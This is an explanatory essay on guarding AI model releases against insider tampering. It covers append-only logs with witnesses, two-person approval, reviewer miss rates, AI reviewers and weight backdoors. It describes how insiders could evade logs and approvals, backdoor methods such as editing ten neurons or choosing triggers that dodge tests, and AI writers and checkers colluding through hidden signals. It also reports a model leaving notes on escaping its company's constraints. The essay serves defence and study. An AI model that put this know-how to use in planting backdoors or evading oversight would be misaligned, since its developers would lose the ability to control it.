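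Because websites need certificates quickly, a certificate log first returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time, called the maximum merge delay. Since the log may also show readers a root that is out of date by the same amount, Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate could be in use for twice the delay before anyone can find it, or two days if the delay is 24 hours. A model release can usually wait a few minutes, so a server seems to have little reason to accept a promise instead of the proof.

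An inclusion proof, like a signature, stays valid after the company retires a release, so the server must also check that the entry is the latest one for its service. To do this, the server needs a recent root from a source that Tom doesn't control.

Somebody still has to read the log. Laurie and colleagues state that certificate logs don't detect bad certificates by themselves, but rely on monitors, which are programs that fetch every new entry and alert the people concerned. A website's owner can easily recognise a certificate they didn't order, but a member of the public can't tell whether a new digest belongs to an authorized model. The best-placed readers of a model log are therefore inside the company. For example, an employee who gets an alert about a release in her name will know whether she approved it.

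The company itself may also want to hide changes, for example because reporting them would trigger a costly review. Nagaraj considers a company that reports nothing, one that logs the digest of a harmless decoy while serving another model, and one that blends the answers of a reported model with those of a hidden one. To catch a company that reports nothing, Nagaraj suggests that the validator put test questions to the live service and compare its answers with the approved model's. The questions must be secret, because a company that knew them could train the hidden model to give the expected answers. Exposing a decoy or a hidden model also requires statements, signed by the hardware, that tie each answer to the weights that produced it.

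### Showing different logs to different readers

An administrator who runs the log can also attack it by showing different versions to different readers, which is known as a split view. Suppose she keeps two versions that are identical through entry 500. She shows the servers a version in which entry 501 records Tom's altered checkpoint, and they load the checkpoint. The auditors see the other version, in which entry 501 is a routine update. Both versions are valid Merkle trees, and each can grow for years with correct consistency proofs.

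Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log can show different records to different readers, so users of their system have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Readers could detect this by comparing the roots they have received, which is called gossip, but the specification leaves the details to others.

A more systematic approach uses independent witnesses, which are organizations outside the company that each keep a record of the last root they signed. When the log grows, a witness asks for a consistency proof from that root to the new one and signs the new root only if the proof is correct. Servers and auditors reject any root without enough witness signatures. An honest witness that has signed a root covering one version of entry 501 will therefore never sign a root covering the other version.

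Requiring more signatures makes it harder for a dishonest administrator to get two versions of the log approved. If a company has five witnesses and requires three signatures, two groups of three may have only one member in common, so a single dishonest witness could let both versions through. If the company requires four, any two groups share at least three members, and the administrator would have to corrupt all three. However, the company then can't release anything while two witnesses are offline.

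Witnesses don't need to see the entries, because consistency proofs contain only digests. An AI company could therefore use an auditor, a large customer or even a competitor as a witness without revealing anything about its models. The most important requirement is that no employee of the company can give the witnesses orders.

### Rewriting recent entries and writing false ones

Whoever runs a log can rewrite its latest entries without risk of detection until someone outside has seen its root. If the company publishes a root every midnight, an administrator who makes a change at nine in the morning has fifteen hours to remove the entry. Publishing roots more often shortens this period. If servers load only checkpoints covered by a root that an outsider has seen, the period ends before the checkpoint goes into service, so the administrator can't use a model and then erase its record undetected.

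Write-once storage, which accepts new data but doesn't let anyone change or delete existing data, helps with the remaining time. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for training data, along with regular rehashing, and it suits a log just as well. It also preserves the entries themselves, whereas a witness's copy of the root would show that somebody had destroyed entry 501 but couldn't restore it. The protection is weaker if the administrator can set how long the storage keeps its data, or can quietly connect the log to a new device.

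Storage devices and witnesses can't stop someone from writing a false entry. Tom might log an adapter with the reason "improves Spanish grammar" when it also plants a backdoor. The company can have the testing system sign and submit its own results so that Tom can't type in a passing score. His reason is still an unverified claim, but the log keeps it under his name. If someone later finds the backdoor, the false reason is evidence that he knew about it, since an honest mistake would be less likely to come with a cover story.

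### Apple's public software log

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, and it uses a public log to restrict which servers can read them. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes a measurement (in effect, a digest) of all the code that runs on these servers in an append-only log. Before sending a request, the user's device obtains a signed statement of what a server is running. The device encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in the log can read it, though a server running unlogged software can still be switched on.

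The check runs on the user's device, so an employee in the data centre can't turn it off. Apple also writes the device's software, so an insider who could change that software might remove the check. To make such a change harder to hide, Apple has released the source code of Thimble, the component that enforces the log on devices, as SecurityWeek reported. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders list the releases, check the log's consistency and download the matching software.

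An insider might prefer to tamper with the answers sent to one person, since fewer people would be likely to notice. Apple tries to prevent this by removing identifying details from requests and sending the requests through a relay run by another company. The attacker then can't easily direct a particular user to a compromised server, and has to risk a broader attack that somebody is more likely to detect.

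In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it doesn't own the machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second append-only record, which lists all the Google hardware in the system and is meant to counter tampering in the supply chain. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) noted that the Google version wasn't yet fully implemented, and Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reported that Apple would add the remaining protections during a summer preview.

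Apple's log is good evidence that a company can make a large service depend on a public record, but weaker evidence about logging weights. Apple protects the integrity of its model files in the same way as its code, but it promises to publish only software for inspection (the operating system, applications and other programs).

### Publishing digests without the model

A developer that keeps its weights secret can't let outsiders download each release, but it could publish only the digests. Apple does this temporarily, since it may publish a release's software up to 90 days after logging its measurement.

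The digest of a weight file reveals nothing useful, because nobody can guess hundreds of billions of numbers. The digest of a short system prompt is riskier, because a rival could hash likely wordings until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing it and giving the number only to auditors.

A public log could reveal how often a developer changes its models and how many versions it runs. Similarly, Laurie and colleagues warn that people can use certificate logs to discover website names that their owners hadn't announced. The developer could publish only the digest of each entry and keep names, reasons and test results in a private copy for investigators.

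Publishing only digests would still commit the developer to a record of its checkpoints. A regulator or court that later obtained a checkpoint could confirm whether that exact checkpoint was in the log and when it was added, so the developer couldn't quietly substitute a cleaner version. But outsiders couldn't tell from a digest what a model does or whether it has a backdoor. Users of an online service also can't hash weights they never receive, so they would need hardware attestation to confirm that the model answering them matches the published digest.

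Nagaraj suggests that a firm could add a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The firm could prove, for instance, that the weights behind a digest stay within an agreed distance of the approved ones. Such proofs still take a great deal of computation for large models, and a small distance wouldn't rule out a backdoor. It is probably more practical to publish the digests and let a few independent auditors examine the weights under a confidentiality agreement.

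### How a log affects an insider

Most logs in use today would deter an insider only through fear of being caught. At xAI, a log of prompt changes would have shown which account altered Grok's instructions and when, but it would not have stopped Grok from using the altered instructions. That fear may be enough to deter an employee who wants to keep their job and avoid prison, provided they know that the log exists and that somebody reads it.

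Deterrence will be less effective against other attackers on the list. Banerjee and Aarne expect an insider who is caught to face criminal prosecution, but a foreign government to face only diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions. An employee working for that government may plan to be abroad before anyone reads the log entry. For a misaligned AI agent, Banerjee and Aarne list retraining, modification or decommissioning, and it is unclear whether these would deter an agent at all.

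Against these attackers, servers must refuse to load any model without a witnessed log entry. This requirement stops Tom from replacing a checkpoint in secret, whether or not he expects to be caught. But if he can write the entry himself and no one else has to approve it, he can still log the altered checkpoint under his own name, and the servers will load it.

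## Requiring two or more people to approve a change

The servers can close this gap by loading a checkpoint only after somebody other than Tom has approved it. Multi-party authorization is a technical rule that lets an action run only after a set number of different people approve it. When that number is two, engineers usually call it the two-person rule.

The best-known two-person rule comes from nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the US military forbade anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon and placed the launch switches for Minuteman missiles too far apart for one officer to turn both. Its definition of the rule requires at least two authorized people, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures", so a second person who can't recognize a dangerous step doesn't count. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that manufacturing, food, medicine and finance have similar rules.

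### From request to release

A company can apply the rule to a model release in five steps:

1. Tom submits a request. It names the digest of the new manifest, the service that will use it, the release it replaces and a time when the request expires.
2. The system selects the people who may approve the request and leaves Tom out.
3. Each approver examines the evidence and signs the whole request with a personal key, ideally one in a separate device.
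4. The system checks that the signatures are valid, that they come from enough different people, that none of them is Tom's and that the request hasn't expired.
5. A release job puts the checkpoint into service, using permissions that neither Tom nor the approvers have. The servers repeat the check before they load the files.

If the request named a folder or "the latest checkpoint", Tom could get approval for a good model and then replace the files. If the request includes the checkpoint's digest, the approval doesn't cover a checkpoint with even one changed weight. The request also needs to name the service, or Tom could use an approval for an internal test to change the public chatbot.

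Checking that the approvers are different people is difficult because one person may control an ordinary account, an administrator's account and several automated ones. A system that only counts accounts would let that person approve their own request, so it needs a reliable list of which accounts belong to which person.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorization before any model goes into production, along with an independent check that the deployed model matches the authorized checkpoint. They would also require multi-party authorization for changes to training datasets and to the algorithms that filter them. These earlier approvals matter because approval at release comes too late to prevent tampering with training.

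Many organizations follow *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control AC-3(2) requires two authorized people to give approval before certain commands run, and each organization chooses the commands. CM-5(4), which fits a model release better, requires two people to approve and implement a change, both with the expertise to judge whether it correctly carries out what the organization agreed to. A company can find people with that expertise for code, but it is less clear what the expertise would be for weights, which no reviewer can read.

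### Choosing the number of approvals

Companies often use an m-of-n rule, under which any m of n eligible people can approve a request. With a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker has to win over three people, and the company can still release a model while two are away. Raising m makes collusion harder but reduces the number of refusals needed to block a release, from three under a 3-of-5 rule to one under a 5-of-5 rule, where a single lost key also blocks it.

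The simplest way to enforce the rule is to give each server the five public keys and have it count valid signatures. Another way is to use a threshold signature, where each of the five people holds a share of one private key and no one ever holds the whole key.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes how to split a key among several people. Suppose the private key is 42 and the rule is that any two of three people can recover it. The software picks a random number, 17, and gives person i the share 42 + 17i, so the three shares are 59, 76 and 93. The first two people can recover the key by calculating 2 × 59 − 76 = 42, and a similar calculation works for any other pair. Real systems use enormous numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, so that one share alone reveals nothing about the key.

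A computer that recovers the key holds the whole key and could sign anything. Threshold signatures avoid this. In a Schnorr signature, a common type, the signer computes k + c × key, where k is a random number used only once and c depends on the digest and other public values. The group can share k in the same way as the key. If k is 10, its first two shares might be 15 and 20. With c = 3, the first person, whose key share is 59, computes 15 + 3 × 59 = 192. The second, whose key share is 76, computes 20 + 3 × 76 = 248. Combining the results gives 2 × 192 − 248 = 136, which equals 10 + 3 × 42, where 42 is the key. This produces the signature without either person learning the key. FROST, a scheme that Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, adds protection against participants who cheat. It also lets the group create the shares together, so nobody sees the whole key at the start.

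A threshold signature looks like an ordinary one, so existing software can check it. For the same reason, it usually doesn't show which members signed. An investigator looking into a bad release will want to know who signed it, so separate signatures in the log seem better for catching insiders. A company could also use both.

### Separate duties, temporary access and emergencies

Requiring two approvals achieves little if one of the approvers also controls the rest of the process. NIST has a control on separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. According to the control's text, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, people who administer access control should not also administer audits. An administrator who ran both the list of approvers and the log could add an accomplice to the list, get a release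 approved and then hide the addition.

Under Anthropic's 2023 proposal, no employee has standing access to critical production systems. Anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for temporary permission and give a business reason. A stolen password is therefore much less useful to an attacker when its owner has no current permission. Anthropic argued that even young AI companies without large budgets can adopt this system.

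Approving access is weaker than approving a change. Suppose a colleague gives Tom an hour of write access to repair a storage fault. She has agreed only to the repair, but he could also use the access to overwrite a checkpoint. To prevent this, the company could require her to approve the exact command, or give no one write access to approved checkpoints.

Emergencies are the usual reason for an exception. NIST advises organizations to consider the danger of waiting for two people when safety requires an immediate response. Another of its controls, AC-3(10), allows an audited override, which the organization limits to certain roles and conditions. An insider could abuse the override by declaring a false emergency or causing a real one.

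In an emergency, a company usually needs to stop a deployed model from doing something harmful, which doesn't require new weights. The company could let one person switch the service off or return it to an earlier release that two people have already approved as a fallback. Anything new would still need the normal approvals.

### Google's rule for production software

Google has used this kind of rule on a large scale. Google (2019) introduced its system as a way to protect user data from employees and from outsiders with stolen employee credentials. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (May 2024) describes the system more fully. Borg is the software that runs hundreds of thousands of jobs across Google's data centres.

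Most of Google's source code requires approval from at least one engineer other than its author. An isolated build system turns the code into a program and signs a record of the source code and settings it used. When someone submits the program to Borg, Google's cluster manager, Borg checks this record against the service's policy. It blocks any job that breaks the policy, even if the person who submitted it is otherwise authorized to run jobs for that service. Settings supplied at launch and changes to the policy need the same review as code.

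A separate process checks running jobs at least once a day and alerts the service's owners to any that don't comply. In an emergency, a developer can override the block by giving a justification. Developers could still abuse the override, but Google logs the justification with a snapshot of the code and immediately notifies its central security team and the team that owns the service.

Under these rules, Tom couldn't edit the line that selects a checkpoint without another engineer seeing it, but he might still be able to replace the files that line points to. Google's description covers code and configuration, so the rules would protect stored weights only if the reviewed line contained their digest and the program checked the weights against it.

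The system also has exceptions. Services that don't handle sensitive data may have a weaker policy or none. Google often can't apply the same review to changes that outside developers make to third-party code. It found that human review before deployment doesn't suit some work, "notably iterative development of machine learning code". Google uses alternative controls for this work but doesn't describe them. This exception could cover much of the daily work at an AI company.

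In November 2025, Lees and Chuvakin (2025), who work on security at Google Cloud, still presented Binary Authorization as Google's way of verifying its code. Google has therefore shown that a very large company can operate with a compulsory second reviewer for ordinary software. It has published much less about whether this works for model weights.

### What Anthropic's second person approves

Anthropic's 2023 proposal was broad enough to cover changes to weights, since it applied two-party control to every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying advanced models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what the company had built by then. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of stricter protections that Anthropic first used for its model Claude Opus 4.

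Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires any employee who needs access to model weights to log in with a physical security key, justify the request and get a second party's authorization at that time. The permission expires automatically. According to Anthropic, this makes it less likely that an attacker who takes over one account will expose the weights. The standard is about theft, and it does not cover the insiders best placed to alter a model.

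An employee would presumably need access to the weights to edit them, so the two-party rule for access probably gives a second person the chance to refuse. But Anthropic doesn't say in the report that anyone approves the edited weights, or that a release needs two approvals. It covers changes separately, under change management for "code repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure". For these repositories, it requires signatures on all code changes, named teams to own the most critical parts, and additional reviews on "some changes". Anthropic also listed change management separately from "two-party authorization for model weight access" when it announced ASL-3.

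The report's clearest reference to approving a deployment is about outside partners that host Anthropic's models. These partners must have multi-party code review, integrity checks and approval controls for model deployments. Anthropic may well have an equivalent rule for itself, since it described only some of more than 100 new controls, but these texts don't show that two people must approve every change to the weights it serves. Anthropic also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so the rule for access probably had some gaps too.

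### The chance of finding an accomplice

Two approvals can't stop two colluding employees. How easily an employee can find an accomplice depends partly on who chooses the approver. Suppose 50 people are eligible, and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to approve a change they know is malicious. The chance that all 50 would refuse is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so an employee who can choose the approver has a 39.5% chance of having at least one willing colleague to choose. If the system assigns the approver at random, the chance that the approver is willing is 1%.

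| Approvals needed besides Tom's request | Chance that enough willing people exist, if Tom chooses | Chance if the system assigns approvers at random |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | 39.5% | 1% |
| Two | 8.9% | 0.01% |

Assigning approvers at random takes very little effort and helps more than adding a second approver whom Tom can choose. The 1% figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how many employees would collude.

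The 39.5% is also an upper limit, because it assumes that Tom can recognize a willing colleague without asking anyone who would report him. If he instead approaches people one at a time, and each honest person he asks has a 10% chance of reporting him, his chance of finding an accomplice before anyone reports him falls to about 9%. If half of them would report him, it falls to 2%. Encouraging employees to report such approaches may therefore help as much as changing the software.

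Random assignment loses much of its value if Tom can cancel a request and resubmit it to get another approver. After ten different approvers, his chance rises from 1% to 9.6%. The system should send a resubmitted request back to its original approver, or at least tell each new approver who has already seen it.

The calculation also assumes that employees decide independently, which they may not do if they share a manager. If there is a 1% chance that an executive orders a malicious release and everyone in the department obeys, choosing two approvers at random from that department leaves a 1% risk, which is 100 times the figure in the table. Choosing approvers from different parts of the company would help, as long as they don't all answer to the same executive. NIST recommends rotating approval duties to reduce collusion.

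### Trying again after a rejection

An insider can get an unauthorized change approved without an accomplice if an honest reviewer misses the problem. Suppose a reviewer overlooks 20% of bad requests and the insider can keep submitting new ones. The chance that at least one of k requests gets through is 1 − 0.8ᵏ. If two reviewers must approve each request and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same bad request only 4% of the time, so the chance is 1 − 0.96ᵏ.

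| Bad requests submitted | One reviewer | Two independent reviewers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 18% |
| 10 | 89% | 34% |

These figures assume that nothing happens to Tom when a reviewer rejects a request. That may be realistic if his sabotage looks like an honest mistake, since engineers submit faulty code all the time. But suppose reviewers recognize another 20% of his requests as deliberate sabotage and report him, and return the remaining 60% for correction. If he keeps trying until he either succeeds or gets caught, the two outcomes are equally likely. If every rejection led to an investigation, he would get only one attempt, with a 20% chance of success.

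A company should keep a record of rejected requests as well as approved ones, because several rejected requests that each look innocent may look suspicious together.

The benefit of a second reviewer also depends on whether the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If the 20% of faulty requests that one reviewer misses have faults nobody could see, a second reviewer will miss them too, and the chance that a faulty request gets through stays at 20%.

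### How well reviewers find planted flaws

Experiments on ordinary code suggest that 20% is an optimistic miss rate. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, paid 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily better at finding them.

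In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested whether 146 people, most of them with at least three years of professional experience, could find a well-known type of flaw in which a program fails to check the data it receives. Many who missed it at first found it after the researchers told them that there was a vulnerability, but 60 of the 146 still didn't. If a company's reviewers missed comparable flaws at that rate, somebody who planted one in each of five changes, each with a different reviewer, would have about a 93% chance of getting at least one through.

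The way a company asks for a review can greatly affect what reviewers find. In a second experiment, *Less Is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues asked some of their 150 participants to pay attention to security, which made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the flaw, didn't significantly improve the result.

These experiments don't measure how a company's own staff would perform on code they know well, and participants in an online study have less reason to be careful than an engineer whose name goes on a release. The flaws were also familiar types of mistake, whereas an insider can study the reviewers and design a flaw they are unlikely to notice. A company could measure how often its own approvers catch problems by occasionally sending them a harmless request with a planted fault. The tests would also give approvers a reason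 to check requests carefully.

### The changes to Grok

xAI's two prompt changes in 2025 show what can happen when a second person's review isn't technically compulsory. According to Fortune, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that the employee who acted alone in February had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Companies need multi-party authorization partly because new employees haven't absorbed the culture, and a release system that refuses an unapproved prompt works the same way for everyone.

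In May the company had a review process, but somebody got round it. According to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Few colleagues are likely to be watching at that hour. NIST's restrictions on changes include "change windows", which are the only times when the system accepts changes. A window might have delayed this change, but only if the person who avoided the review couldn't also avoid the window.

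Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes two xAI remedies, published prompts and a round-the-clock team, that can catch a bad change only after it has taken effect. xAI also promised "additional checks and measures", a phrase Bloomberg Law quoted too. These could have prevented bad changes, but xAI's statement didn't explain what they were or how the employee had avoided the old ones. In July 2025 the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked xAI which checks it had introduced.

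By then Grok had posted a series of antisemitic messages. xAI blamed an update to code that supplied Grok's instructions and did not call the update unauthorized. A required second approval would have helped only if the approver had foreseen how Grok would behave under the new instructions.

### When every approver sees the same false screen

The February 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit was a more serious failure, because the approval rule worked as designed. Thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion from a wallet that required several people's signatures. The signers, including Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, believed they were approving a routine transfer between the company's own wallets.

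Sygnia, a security firm that investigated for Bybit, found that the attackers had altered the website of Safe, the service the signers used to prepare their transactions. Safe traced the break-in to the computer of one of its developers. The altered code became active only for a couple of wallet addresses, including Bybit's, so other customers had little chance of noticing it. The signers' screens showed the expected transfer, but the data they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. About two minutes after the theft, the attackers restored a clean version of the website.

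All the signatures were genuine and came from different people. Adding another signer who used the same website would probably have made no difference.

A model release has the same weakness if every approver relies on one internal web page. An engineer able to edit that page could show them the digest and test results of a good checkpoint while their keys signed a request to release a different one. The approvers need a way to check the release without relying on that page. Each could use software from a different team to recompute the digest from the files and compare it with the one in the evaluators' signed report. The device that holds the key should also display the digest it is about to sign, or refuse to sign one that doesn't match the report. Software should make the comparison because people are poor at comparing 64-character strings.

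### Whether more checks can make things worse

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, gave three reasons why adding guards to a nuclear site might make it less secure. One of the new guards might be an insider who attacks the site. Guards may also become less careful because they expect others to do the work. Finally, managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

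Sagan's first argument depends on one person being able to act alone. If each of 50 guards could open the vault alone, and each had a 1% chance of being an attacker, the chance of having at least one attacker would again be 39.5%. Making more people eligible to approve releases similarly raises the risk when Tom can choose among them. Requiring more approvals for each release lowers the risk, because an attacker then needs several people at once. A company that follows his reasoning would therefore keep the list of approvers short but still require a second approval.

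The argument about carelessness is more worrying for an approval rule. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of bad requests will together miss 4%. If each becomes less careful because the other is also checking, and starts to miss 45%, together they will miss about 20%, so paying for the second reviewer will have added no protection.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that this is a real danger. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine at a children's hospital, where a second nurse had to check many of the doses. Nurses nearly always followed the rule, but the second nurse rarely worked independently, usually because the first had already shared information such as the expected dose. Errors were no less common with these checks than when one nurse checked alone. An approver who reads Tom's summary before looking at the test results is in much the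 same position as the second nurse.

Researchers who study organizations with unusually good safety records have been more favourable to redundancy. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) attributes some of the success of flight operations on US aircraft carriers to the crews' constant cross-checking of decisions. Todd La Porte also objected that Sagan's earlier book, *The Limits of Safety*, had treated two compatible lines of research as rival theories. However, the carrier crews were guarding mainly against accidents, and their colleagues generally wanted them to succeed, whereas an insider will look for the moments when the second person isn't paying attention.

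Sagan doesn't reject redundancy in general, and his objections seem to only limit when a second approver is worth having. The approver should look at the evidence before hearing the requester's account of it, and should have to record what they checked. Managers also shouldn't treat two signatures as a reason to shorten the tests.

### AI systems as authors and reviewers

These rules assume that the author and the approver are people. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and Transformer reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. AI systems have also begun to review code. Anthropic said in its 2025 report that it was using Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to speed up re-review of small updates to code that people had already approved.

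Suppose Tom asks an AI agent to write a change to the serving code. If the company treats the agent as the author, Tom can approve the change as the second party, so only one human is involved. If another agent approves it, possibly no human has read the code. NIST calls for two "individuals", by which it plainly meant people. The sensible reading for an AI company is that whoever started the agent counts as the author, and a different person must approve the change.

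An AI reviewer can still be useful as an extra check. It can read every line of every change without getting tired, and Tom can't bribe it or appeal to friendship. It could also compare the digest in each request with the evaluators' report. If agents produce far more code than people can read, human approvers without AI help might approve changes after only a quick glance.

Two copies of the same model are more like one person with two accounts than like two people. They have the same weights, so a backdoor in the copy that writes the code is also in the copy that reviews it. Different models share some errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially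 similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study tested question answering, so it doesn't give a miss rate for code review, but it is a good reason not to multiply two models' miss rates as if they were independent.

Copies of a model might also cooperate deliberately. Transformer cites a Reuters report that a model inside OpenAI left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could get free of the company's internal constraints. This makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that one agent would approve another's sabotage, though leaving notes falls well short of that.

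In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) studied collusion between an AI that writes code and an AI that checks it for backdoors, using GPT-4 in both roles. The writer might put a secret signal in its code so that the checker would recognize it and let the code through. To counter this, they had a weaker but more trusted model edit the code to remove possible signals, and they mixed in code with known backdoors to see whether the checker reported them. Newer models may be better than GPT-4 at recognizing which samples are tests. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a simpler precaution for government users, who could buy AI systems from several developers and have the systems check each other's work. A backdoor planted at one developer would then be less likely to affect the reviewer as well.

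An agent with stolen credentials could also try to approve a change in a human's name. Anthropic requires physical security keys for access to weights. Requiring approvers to touch their keys for each request would make this kind of impersonation harder, because software can't physically touch a key. The agent would then have to persuade the person holding the key to approve the change, and that person may be relying on a summary the agent wrote.

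## Whether an approver can tell what new weights do

An approver cannot read a new checkpoint the way they would read a change to code. At one weight per second, looking through 200 billion weights would take more than 6,000 years. Approvers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, mostly test results and comparisons with weights the company has already approved.

### Behavioural tests and hidden triggers

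Tests are good at finding changes that affect many answers, but a backdoor affects very few. Two studies from 2026 show that an ordinary test may reveal very little about a backdoor.

In November, Microsoft Research described Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by altering about ten neurons (units that each combine their inputs using their own weights). These neurons rarely activate, so the model's ordinary behaviour hardly changes. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with eight billion weights. The researcher altered ten neurons and had the model repair a web server as an agent. It worked normally for three turns, but when the server returned a "connection refused" error, the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. A neuron in a model of this size typically has about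 12,000 weights, so the edit would have changed roughly 0.0015% of the model.

According to Microsoft's blog post, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, the altered model "passes all evaluations" until the trigger appears. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, but an insider would need little to carry it out. The Russian-language article *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) reports that an attacker needs permission to change the checkpoint and only enough computing power to run the model, both of which Tom has. An attacker may not need much expertise either, since Microsoft says that Claude discovered most of the technique on its own.

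*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) is the other research, and describes the attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe that changed about 0.02% of a model's weights. The researchers tested it on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion weights and a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that it looks up as it processes text. They altered 32.8 million weights that control how the model uses the table, and left the table and the rest of the model unchanged. They wanted the model to fulfil harmful requests only when the prompt contained a code of three letters and four digits.

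They made one altered version for each of two standard collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and tested it on requests they had kept out of its training. The table gives the share of requests that each model fulfilled:

| Model and prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, no code | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with code | 3.5% | 0.0% |
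| Altered, no code | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with code | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the answers. A person reviewed the 165 answers that the altered models gave with the code and disagreed with GPT-4o on only two.

An approver who didn't know the code would see the altered model fulfil one HarmBench request where the original fulfilled two, and might conclude that the change had made the model slightly safer. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the altered model got 84 right and the original got 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

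Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on a tiny model with 14.2 million weights that only chose among five tools. The backdoor worked on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and misfired on 0.1% of matching inputs without it. The attack was less reliable on Qwen, but a backdoor that works half the time is still useful to an attacker who can repeat the request.

If 100,000 test prompts produce no bad answers, an approver can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 prompts of the same kind would produce one. That is reassuring about accidental faults but much less so about a backdoor, because the attacker will choose a trigger that prompts of that kind don't contain. About 176 million codes fit the pattern of letters and digits used for the trigger in the Qwen experiment, and an approver wouldn't know the pattern.

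Microsoft recommends adding tests for hidden triggers, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Testers could set a computer's clock forward to 2027, which was the trigger in another Lazarus demonstration, or make a server return common errors. Either test might find a simple backdoor, but one that needs several triggers at once is harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs, for example, both an American codebase and the name of a particular company, so that it stays dormant in the developer's own tests. Trying every combination of 50 common errors, 365 dates and 100 company names would take about 1.8 million tests. An insider who has seen the list of tests can also choose a trigger that isn't on it, so it seems sensible to keep some tests secret from the engineers who submit releases.

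### Searching the weights for signs of tampering

An approver inside the company has access to the model's weights as well as its answers, and software can search the weights for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards one such scanner. AI News (2026) reported that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model give a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

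Finding 88% of the backdoors is impressive, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The Hacker News (2026) also noted that the method works best on backdoors with fixed outputs. The method relies partly on the fact that models can leak fragments of memorized training data. Somebody who edits neurons directly doesn't need to train the model on poisoned examples, so the model may have none to leak.

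For Lazarus, Microsoft suggests using advanced AI agents as auditors. Its researchers found that agents could spot the unusual weights when asked to look. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the principal researcher, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft had given no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He also said that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch an attacker "designing around the scanner".

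His point about false positives matters most to a company that scans everything. Suppose a company scans 1,000 checkpoints a year and somebody has tampered with one of them. If the scanner wrongly flags 2% of clean checkpoints, the company will have to investigate about 20 clean ones to find the bad one, assuming the scanner flags it at all. After a dozen false alarms, an approver may start to approve flagged checkpoints without investigating them. Without published error rates, nobody outside Microsoft can say whether this would happen, so it is better to use a scan to decide which checkpoints to investigate than to decide which to approve.

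### Comparing new weights with approved ones

Papailiopoulos said that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the original ones. Software can subtract each old weight from the new one and show which parts of the model changed and by how much. Microsoft recommends doing this before deployment and after every update. It expects ordinary fine-tuning to make small changes to many weights, whereas implanting a backdoor in a few neurons tends to change those neurons a lot.

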